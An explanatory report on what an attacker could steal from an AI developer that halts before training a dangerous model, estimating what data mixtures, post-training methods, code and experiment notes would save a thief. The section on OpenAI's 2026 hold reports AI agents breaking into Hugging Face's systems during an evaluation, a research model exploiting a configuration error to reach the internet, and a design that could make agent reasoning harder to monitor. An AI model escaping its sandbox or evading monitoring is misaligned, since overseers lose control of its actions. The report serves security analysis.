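# What can be stolen when an AI developer stops before training a dangerous model

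## What is left to steal when a developer stops before training?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Developers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produce these models through a very long computation called training. Sometimes a developer decides that a planned model would be too dangerous to make, at least for now, and stops before training begins. The model can't be stolen because it doesn't exist, but the developer still has its data, code, plans and experimental results, and a thief with enough computing power could try to build the model from those. How serious this risk is depends first on what there is to steal.

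### How a frontier model comes to exist

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer shows the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network gets one wrong. The file of numbers left after training is called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips to load it on can run the model.

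The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect raw data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or useless material. In pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This yields a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes and extends what the model can do by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or attempt tasks and receive a reward for good results (reinforcement learning, or RL). Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Since early 2025, post-training and extra computing at the time of use have supplied a growing share of the improvement in new models. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds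 of millions of dollars.

Because a full-size run costs so much, developers usually test design changes on small models first. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of model-building by a company that trains and hosts open models, describes the usual method. A team starts from a design that already works, changes one ingredient, and trains a small model to see whether the change helps. If it does, the team keeps the change and runs the next test on the improved design. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives an example. The team wanted to replace the network's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the input, with a version that takes less memory. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to test the new version. It performed as well as the old one, so they adopted it.

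Intuition is a poor substitute for this kind of testing. According to Hugging Face, training small models on papers from a big preprint archive can make them worse, though one would expect scientific papers to be excellent training material. The reason it gives is that academic prose is so unlike the varied text that models learn best from. A developer learns such things by using experiment compute, which is the computing that goes into tests, failed attempts and other research outside the final training run.

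*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest public view of how the experiments relate to the final run. The institute's researchers worked out their recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to one with 32 billion. Training the large model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This covers running a recipe the team already had, with no substantial new research. Olmo 3 is tiny by frontier standards, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier run. The order of work is more relevant here, because most of the thinking came before the expensive computation.

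The weights are the product, and the training recipe is everything a team needs to make them except the chips. Developers measure the compute that turns a recipe into weights in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The existing models that Ettinger and colleagues compared when designing their tests took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

### An inventory on the day of the stop

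Frontier companies keep their recipes secret, but several open projects publish theirs in full. These projects' release lists are a decent guide to what a company must have on its own servers. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, the code for cleaning it, the training code, the tests, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips, including checkpoints from six stages, configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds the pool of annotated answers its developers used to build their post-training data.

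Apart from the checkpoints and logs that only the final training run can produce, nearly everything on these lists exists before that run starts. The table applies this to a developer that stops just before pretraining.

| What the developer holds | What it contains | Its state on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaned text, code and other material, with a data mixture for each stage | Ready, since pretraining cannot start without it |
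| Architecture and settings | The network's layout and size, learning rates, token budgets | Ready, though staff may adjust settings during a run |
| Code | Programs for cleaning data, training and testing | In working order on smaller models |
| Scaling-law fits | Curves that predict a large run's result from smaller ones | Ready |
| Trial models | Weights of the small models from the experiments | Ready, and much weaker than the planned model |
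| Post-training material | Example answers, human preferences, practice tasks with automatic graders | Partly ready |
| Records | Results, logs, notes on what failed | As good as the staff's note-keeping |
| Staff memory | Tacit knowledge: skill that people have not written down, or cannot | Intact while people stay |

The "Data" row covers both the material and the instructions for using it. Ettinger and colleagues published a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens for pretraining, and separately the mix of about 6 trillion that they trained on, in which the better sources may appear several times. The instructions can be very detailed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), on a model named Soofi S, breaks down 26.68 trillion tokens by source across three phases of training, and lists every setting and the token budget of each phase.

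The architecture may be the least secret part. The Soofi S team adopted a published design, Nemotron 3 Nano, and Hugging Face describes this as normal practice. The Chinese model Kimi K2, for example, started from the architecture of its rival DeepSeek-V3. A thief could not look up the changes a developer made to the public design, or the changes it tried and dropped.

The developer has also had to work out how to measure its trial models. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics or programming, so a change that would help a large model may not visibly change a small one's score. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, even when it would not have produced that answer itself. They took the negative logarithm of that probability and divided it by the length of the answer in bytes, so a lower number means the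 model is closer to getting the answer right. Knowing which measurements on small models to trust is part of a recipe, and that team needed an analysis of dozens of existing models to find out.

Stopping before pretraining affects post-training most. The developer can build the practice tasks and graders in advance and try them on older models. But Ettinger and colleagues found the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, too undeveloped for them to work out the right settings in advance. They ran several experiments on each new base model to find them, including four parallel runs at different learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) for supervised fine-tuning alone. A developer with no base model can't have run these experiments yet, so its recipe still lacks the right post-training settings for that model.

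Published papers mostly leave out failures. Hugging Face wrote its playbook partly to document them, including a training run that the team restarted after 1 trillion tokens. A company's internal notes would include many more, and its staff would remember others that nobody wrote down. The items in the inventory vary a good deal in their value to a thief.

### RAND's definition of algorithmic insights

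In July 2026 RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published the first systematic framework for protecting this kind of know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it cheaper to train or better at its tasks. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. The paper sorts insights into three classes by when a developer uses them.

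Training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, was a training-time insight before it became public, as were mixture-of-experts designs, which save computing by sending each token through only part of the network. Scaling-law discoveries and new ways of cleaning data also count. Post-training insights improve a base model at comparatively low cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable when someone uses it. A developer might store the weights at lower precision, have a small model draft text for a large one to check, or write scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The categories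 overlap, since RAND's definition lists scaffolding under inference and its appendix of examples lists it under post-training.

If a developer stops before the final training run, a thief can still steal something from each of the three classes. Even the inference insights remain, since the developer can use them on the models it already has.

RAND's definition excludes compute, model weights, raw datasets, and public machine-learning knowledge, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Excluding datasets makes sense for a study of know-how, but it makes RAND's category narrower than a training recipe, which contains cleaned data as well as many insights. A thief who got into a developer's research systems might steal both.

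Weights sit in one or a few files, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place insights in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, often in several of these at once. They also range in size from a trick that fits into a couple of sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. This is why RAND needed a separate set of security levels for insights.

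### What does not exist yet

The most important thing a thief can't steal is the planned model's weights, because they were never trained. A thief who had the weights could run the model at once and train it further, while one who stole the training recipe would still have to find the chips and engineers, then wait for the run to finish.

There is also no running service to imitate. When a model is available to users, outsiders can collect its answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But before the final training run, outsiders can distill only from the developer's older models and those of its competitors.

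Nobody has proof that the dangerous ability would have appeared. The developer may have good reason to expect it, based on its scaling-law fits or the behaviour of earlier models. But the same report notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and a thief who takes the developer's files will share that uncertainty.

None of this applies to models the developer has already finished. Their weights are still on its servers and are worth stealing for their own sake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so a thief who steals a finished model may learn part of the recipe for the planned one if the two share a design.

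### OpenAI's hold in August 2026

A stop can be partial and temporary, as OpenAI's was in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

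OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, but it stopped late, when Astra itself already existed. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anyone who stole Astra's weights in August would have had a model with the ability that worried OpenAI, without needing the recipe for training it. The hold kept out of reach only the weights that the larger runs would have produced, which did not exist and whose abilities nobody had measured.

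OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the hold to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards, and it was improving the reward models that score a model's work during RL. This was sensible, but it presumably left the company with more know-how at the end of August than at the beginning. Some of that know-how had little to do with the held run. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI had used a new method to make Astra more efficient, which alarmed some safety experts because it could make an agent's reasoning harder to monitor. Such a method is an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, and holding back a later run does not remove it from the company's code or its employees' heads.

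OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A developer that stopped earlier in development, before pretraining a new base model, would leave less to steal than OpenAI did in either month. A thief could take the recipe for the new model, without the final post-training settings, and finished weights only for older models.

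## What does each part of a training recipe save an attacker?

A thief with a training recipe can skip many of the experiments that produced it. The final training run may also need less compute than it would with the thief's own methods. Some parts of a recipe save far more than others, and open projects have published enough controlled comparisons to give a rough idea of the differences.

### How a better method shortens a training run

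Researchers use an efficiency multiplier to describe how much compute a technique saves on a training run. To calculate it, they train one model with the technique and one without it, then divide the compute the model without it needed to reach a given score by the compute the other model needed.

Suppose a company's final training run would take 300 days on the chips it has. A technique with a 3x multiplier cuts the FLOP needed to a third, so the same chips finish in 100 days. The company could also keep the run at 300 days and get a model that would have taken 900 days without the technique. A thief who is short of chips might well prefer the better model.

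Research across the whole field normally produces multipliers of this size. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that cost falls about fourfold a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). A stolen 3x multiplier is therefore worth about a year of average progress.

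A multiplier is meaningful only relative to what the thief would otherwise have done. Most of the gains described below come from open projects, so anyone can have them for free. A thief gains from a secret recipe only to the extent that it is better than the best public one. Nobody outside the frontier companies knows how much better the secret recipes are, but the public measurements show how much can depend on a single choice.

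### Data: filters, mixture and order

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and most of the web is poor training material, so developers use a filter to select which documents to keep. The data mixture sets how much of each source the model is trained on and when.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) varied only the data, keeping the model, training code and settings fixed at each scale. They drew on a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and ran 416 baseline experiments. One set compared seven ways of picking good documents, using models with 1.4 billion weights. They scored each model on 22 tasks, on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect). With only basic cleaning, the model scored 27.5. The best method, a simple classifier that looks at words and short word sequences, raised the score to 30.2. Keeping the pages most likely to attract links lowered it to 26.1.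 Two other methods also did slightly worse than basic cleaning, though the team had too few repeat runs to be sure of such small differences.

That classifier learns from examples of good text, and the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of method. In models with 7 billion weights, using Wikipedia as the example gave a score of 35.7, while using answers to instructions plus popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms gave 41.0. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score by 2.3 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, 7-billion-weight models scored between 35% and 44% depending on details of the filter.

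A thief who learns the winning choice can skip the comparison. Each of these larger trials took about 3,700 hours on one high-end chip, or about 22,000 hours for all six variants. The result can be stated in one sentence: use these two sources as examples and keep the top tenth. It would be hard to work out by thinking alone, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training data. But a capable attacker could also find it without stealing anything, because the ranking of data sets on 1.4-billion-weight models closely matched the ranking on the larger ones (a correlation of 0.96), and a trial at the smaller size takes only 240 chip-hours.

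*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to choose the data mixture for the Olmo 3 models. A team trains many tiny models, each on different proportions of the sources, and fits a formula that predicts performance from those proportions. The team then solves for the proportions with the best predicted performance. The number of tiny models grows linearly with the number of sources. The researchers settled on 3(*m* + 1) training runs for *m* sources, or 195 runs for the 64 sources in their largest test.

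In a check on models with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the best mixture reached the same final performance as the natural one, in which each source appears in proportion to its size, with 3.05 times less training. This is close to the 3x in the worked example. But the natural mixture is a weak baseline. Developers often tune proportions by hand, so a thief with some experience would gain less than 3x.

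A thief probably won't have exactly the same data as the developer, but a stolen mixture can still be useful. Chen and colleagues changed their set of sources five times, each time keeping the old proportions among the unaffected sources and recomputing only the rest. This gave 95% of the benefit of recomputing the whole mixture, with 74% fewer runs. The method works less well when new and old sources affect the same abilities, or when the thief has too little of a source and must repeat it too often.

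The order of the data also matters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes significant gains on many tests from a specialised mix introduced late in pretraining. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built a new late-stage mix of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. They tested sources one at a time, then tested complete candidate mixes. The architecture and settings stayed much the same as in OLMo 2. Between the two 32-billion-weight base models, the average score rose from 20.5 to 39.7 on programming tests and from 53.9 to 61.9 on mathematics, but fell from 75.3 to 74.5 on science multiple-choice questions. This wasn't a controlled test, but the data probably account for most of the change.

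### Architecture and settings

Teams compare architectures by training each candidate at several sizes and plotting its score against the FLOP it used. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports such a comparison for hybrid models, which replace some transformer layers with layers of another kind. The hybrids had an advantage in mathematics, code and question answering. One design with especially few transformer layers also scaled very well, probably because it needed fewer FLOP.

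A thief who steals the chosen architecture doesn't have to repeat this grid of training runs. But good architectures are widely published, so attackers can already get a strong one for free. DataComp-LM's 7-billion-weight model used a standard transformer and came close to the average score of Meta's Llama 3 8B on a broad set of tests, even though Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

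Settings are the numbers that govern training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments of its weights). Some are hard to guess. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of the 7-billion-weight version. They call this unintuitive, though a batch twice as large partly compensates for it. An outsider extending the smaller model's settings could easily have lowered the learning rate instead.

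Their search for a learning rate in supervised fine-tuning took four runs, each using 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of 36,864 chip-hours. Someone who already knew the best rate could have done one run and saved about 27,600 chip-hours. The developer hasn't been able to do this search for the planned model yet, so a thief would still have to do it.

### Code for training on many chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers write software that splits the work across thousands of them, keeps them in step and restarts the run after a crash. The quality of this code changes how long a run takes without changing the FLOP it needs:

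training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. Ettinger and colleagues reached 43% on their smaller model and 41% on the larger one. An attacker whose code reached only 20% would need about twice as long on the same chips, even if the rest of the recipe were identical.

The Allen Institute for AI says its 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model needed 2.5 times fewer chip-hours per token than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. The institute made this comparison itself, and its model is slightly smaller. It also reports that better algorithms and infrastructure made its reinforcement learning four times faster. A thief may not get the full benefit of such gains, because engineers tune code to particular chips and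 networks. The institute has also published its code, so an attacker may not need to steal any code.

### Post-training methods and practice tasks

The clearest public case of missing details comes from reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DAPO* (2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to get similar results with GRPO, the published algorithm that DeepSeek had used.

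GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. A simple rule gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, but limits how far any probability can move at a time.

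The team applied this to Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model, and tested the result on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The trained model scored 30, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They then added changes one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | What it does | AIME 2024 score |
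|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit, instead of punishing them | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions the model always or never gets right | 50 |

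Dynamic sampling follows from the formula. If all 16 answers are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Clip-Higher is an even smaller change. The usual limit lets a probability rise by a factor of 1.2, so a token with a 1% chance can reach only 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) explains how DAPO differs from GRPO in only a short passage.

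These few changes raised the test score by 20 points. The full method also beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but the saving in compute was less than half, because dynamic sampling makes the model write extra answers that the algorithm discards. The evidence is also limited because the team tested one base model on one subject and added the changes in a single order. The team worked out the details on its own less than two months after DeepSeek's paper, so a skilled competitor would have saved weeks rather than years by stealing them.

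Practice tasks are another part of post-training that takes work to build. The DAPO team collected 17,000 mathematics questions and wanted every answer to be a whole number, which a simple program can check. If an answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for *a* + *b* + *c*. Anyone who hears the idea can copy it, but assembling the collection takes time. Each task in which a model works on a computer also needs software for the model to act in and a reliable way to grade the result.

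Post-training know-how is useful even to an attacker who doesn't rebuild the planned model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training methods are relatively cheap to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a public base model.

### Notes on what failed

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of some training efforts, or about 4.5 hours for every hour spent on the final model. A thief with the complete recipe benefits from much of this work without reading any notes, because the recipe leaves out the methods that failed.

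The notes become useful when the thief has to change something, such as the mixture if they have different data. RegMix, an earlier published method, recommended using models with just 1 million weights for the swarm. Chen and colleagues found that rankings at that size were unreliable. Their correlation with the results of 1-billion-weight models was 0.73, compared with above 0.89 for models with 15 million weights or more. A thief who followed the published advice could train hundreds of tiny models and choose a poor mixture, a mistake that one line in a developer's notes would prevent.

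The 82% is the most such notes could save, and the true figure must be well below it. Some of the developer's exploration is specific to its own data and chips, so the thief will still have to do some exploration on their own.

### Why the gains don't simply multiply

The multipliers in a stolen recipe can't simply be multiplied together, because their savings can overlap. Suppose two thirds of a data set is useless. A filter that removes all the useless text gives a 3x multiplier. A weaker filter that removes three quarters of the useless text leaves half the data set, for a 2x multiplier. Using both gives 3x, not 6x, because the stronger filter already removes everything the weaker one would catch.

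Developers often add Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to web text. Li and colleagues found that this raised the score by 2.2 points with C4, a weakly filtered web data set, and by 1.4 with a better one, but lowered it by 1.2 with their own best-filtered data. Someone who measured the benefit of these sources on C4 and added it to the benefit of the best filter would have wrongly expected the combination to beat the filter alone.

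Multipliers may also apply to different parts of the work. Olmo 3's final reinforcement-learning runs took about 5 of the project's 56 days. Without the fourfold speed-up, they might have taken 20 days and the whole project 71. So a 4x gain in one stage shortened the project by a factor of less than 1.3.

The saving also depends on the test used to measure it. DataComp-LM's saving over Llama 3 8B holds for a broad average of language tasks, but DataComp-LM reports that its models were weaker at code and mathematics. A thief who wants a model for breaking into computers can't assume the same saving. Some multipliers also change with the size of the training run.

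Some gains do combine well. Li and colleagues found that improvements in data were largely independent of the training settings, and higher utilisation shortens a run whatever the recipe. But the only way to find out whether parts work together is to test them together, as Ettinger and colleagues did with their candidate mixes. The developer of a complete recipe has already done this at small scale, which saves a thief the testing they would need to do if they had collected fragments from several companies.

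### Which parts are easiest to steal, and which are worth most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight can leak. Size is how much information the insight contains, and access is how many people need it for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as code, documents or someone's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from a product's behaviour. They add transferability, or how well an insight works on other models and hardware, because it affects what the insight is worth to a thief.

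They don't assess how much damage stealing a particular insight would do. The table is a rough ranking by value, based on these properties and the results above.

| Part | Size and medium | Transferability | Ease of theft | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training methods | A few formulas and settings | High, including to public base models | Easy | High |
| Data filters, mixture and order | A few pages of rules and proportions | Good, even if some sources change | Easy | High |
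| Practice tasks and graders | Large collections of tasks and software | Good | Fairly hard | High |
| Notes on failures | Scattered across documents, messages and memory | Good | Hard to collect in full | Medium |
| Training code | Up to tens of thousands of lines | Best on similar chips | Fairly hard | Medium |
| Architecture | A short description | High | Easy | Medium, given good public designs |
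| Settings | A handful of numbers | Low | Very easy | Low without the rest |

The data row covers the instructions for building the training set but leaves out the text itself, which is much harder to move. DataComp-LM's pool of 240 trillion tokens takes up 370 terabytes compressed. At that rate, a training set of 6 trillion tokens would fill about 9 terabytes, while a person could memorise the main rules for building it.

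Some of the small items are even easier to steal because many people need access to them. Everyone who launches or debugs a run may need to see its settings, and research teams often have to share training-time insights widely among their members. Outsiders can sometimes infer parts of an architecture from a released model's speed and answers, but this mainly exposes methods that the developer has already used in its products.

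Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer's attention mechanism. It changed the whole field, yet someone could have given it away in a phone call or at a party. In the table, too, valuable items are among both the easiest and the hardest to steal.

Amodei made a similar point when he warned about industrial espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no examples and was asking for government help against spies, so the figure isn't a measurement. It is plausible, though, because a trick with a 1.5x multiplier would save $100 million the first time a company used it on a final training run that would otherwise cost $300 million. DAPO's changes show that a few lines of code can matter a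 great deal, but they don't show that any particular secret is worth $100 million.

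## What would rebuilding from a stolen recipe cost, and how long would it take?

A developer pays for the experiments that produce a recipe, then for the final training run that turns the recipe into weights. Someone who steals the recipe avoids part of the cost of the experiments but still has to pay for the training run. The saving depends on how much each costs and on how many experiments the thief repeats.

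### How developers spend their compute

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models write), basic research, and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's total R&D computing budget was about $5 billion in 2024, compared with $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax over twelve-month periods ending in 2025.

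MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They didn't disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu worked this out from the FLOP that each released model took to train:

cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and ran at roughly 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and less for RL. They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result varied. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because the company also makes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a little too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's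 experiments.

The OpenAI figure rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI, the research institute that published all three estimates, started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents included projections for the end of the year and spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At the chip prices above, that training would have cost between $130 million and almost $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 9.6% is a rough number.

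All these percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because jobs crash and researchers stop to look at results. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Two open projects have published measurements from their own logs, which avoids most of this guesswork. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 models. Development took 6.85 million of them, which gives the 82% for exploratory work. Experiments took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, 91% to 93% for RL, and 97.5% for the specialised data mixes that come late in pretraining. Pretraining has the lowest share because its final run is so large compared with the trials before it. The count excludes another 4.9 million hours that the team spent producing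 synthetic data on a different type of chip.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that final training took less than 4% of the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the ordinary language model inside Moshi, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had no close predecessor. New ideas need far more experiments than familiar ones, so the recipe for an unusual model probably saves a thief more compute than the recipe for a slightly larger version of an old one.

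Experiments used to take a smaller share of compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Morrison and an earlier team found that development took about 50% of compute for the previous Olmo models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to additional training stages, each of which needs its own tests. If they are right, a stolen recipe is becoming more valuable relative to the training run it describes.

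### What a thief saves

Let *E* be the cost of the experiments and *F* the cost of the final run. A developer starting without the recipe pays:

*E* + *F*

A thief who has the recipe pays:

(1 − *s*)*E* + (1 + *r*)*F*

Here *s* is the share of the experiments that the thief can skip by having the recipe, and *r* is the thief's extra spending on failed runs, measured in final runs. If the thief throws away one complete run before getting a good one, *r* is 1. *E* already includes the developer's own failures.

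OpenAI's rounded figures for 2024 give *E* = $4.5 billion and *F* = $0.5 billion. The table shows what rebuilding would cost under different assumptions.

| Case | *s* | *r* | Experiments | Final runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | | | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| The recipe is complete and works first time | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The thief repeats a fifth of the experiments and wastes half a run | 0.8 | 0.5 | $0.9 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.65 billion |
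| The thief repeats half the experiments and wastes a full run | 0.5 | 1 | $2.25 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.25 billion |
| The thief repeats most of the experiments and wastes two runs | 0.2 | 2 | $3.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.1 billion |

With these figures, the cost of rebuilding depends most on how many experiments the thief has to repeat. Repeating a tenth of them costs $450 million, almost as much as a second final run. In the last row, the theft saves no compute.

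An attacker could also train with the best public methods and make up for their inefficiency with more compute. If the secret recipe is three times as compute-efficient as the public one, matching the planned model would take three times the compute, at a cost of $1.5 billion. That is less than half the cost of stealing the recipe and repeating half the experiments. This approach works only if public methods can produce the dangerous ability at all and the attacker has enough chips and data for a run three times as large. Still, it limits how much anyone should be willing to pay for an incomplete recipe.

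The model leaves out wages. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff cost about a third as much as R&D compute at MiniMax in 2025 and about two fifths as much at Z.ai. These figures include employees who don't do research. A thief would need fewer researchers than the original developer but would still have to pay engineers to prepare and run the training.

### Why $4.5 billion is too high for one model

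OpenAI spent the $5 billion on all its R&D compute in 2024. Around that time it released or announced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, several reasoning models and a video generator, Sora Turbo. The $0.5 billion for final runs covers all of these. A thief who wants one language model has no use for the video experiments, or for early research on models that OpenAI might not build for years.

The 2024 total omits research done in 2023 that contributed to 2024 models, which is a smaller error in the other direction. The missing spending was probably modest by comparison, because OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2024.

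Suppose the experiments for a single model cost $1.5 billion and the final run costs $0.5 billion, so an honest developer pays $2 billion. A perfect recipe would cut that to the $0.5 billion for the final run. But a thief with a mediocre recipe who repeats half the experiments and wastes one run pays $1.75 billion, only an eighth less than the honest developer. The case for stealing a mediocre recipe therefore depends heavily on counting all of OpenAI's research spending as the cost of one model.

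### How many experiments would a thief repeat?

Companies behind the frontier learn from the leaders by reading papers, hiring people, hearing rumours and training on the answers of rival models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more of their R&D compute on experiments than on final runs. If learning from others could replace experiments, most of that compute should go to final runs, so both companies still seem to need experiments of their own.

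Denain and Wu are more cautious about the same data. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect if it can skip some experiments. It also reportedly extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and data from three companies, with wide margins of error, isn't enough to draw a firm conclusion.

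The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows that a company with only fragments of a recipe still has most of the work to do, but a thief with all the files should have considerably less. As far as anyone knows, neither company has ever had a competitor's full code, data mixtures and test results. Both also want to improve on what others have done, which takes experiments that a copyist could skip.

Moshi provides a closer comparison. After building the main speech model, Kyutai trained a variant to generate artificial conversations, using slightly different methods in the later stages. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that the final run took 0.9% of the post-training compute for the main model, but 10.6% for the variant. Total post-training compute therefore fell from about 110 times the final run to about 9 times. For fine-tuning, the last stage, it fell from 50 times to about 12. If the two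 jobs are comparable, knowing the recipe saved the team about 92% of the experiments in post-training and 77% in fine-tuning.

These numbers are probably optimistic for a thief, because Kyutai had its own code and the people who wrote it, whereas a thief may have only files. But the variant wasn't an exact copy, and some of the extra experiments must have gone into the changes. This is also only one project, and a small one by frontier standards.

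A thief who only wants a working model can skip most of the developer's safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a design to measure its effect. This work took 11% of the compute Kyutai used for Moshi. Kyutai did it to check its choices, write its paper and prepare the release.

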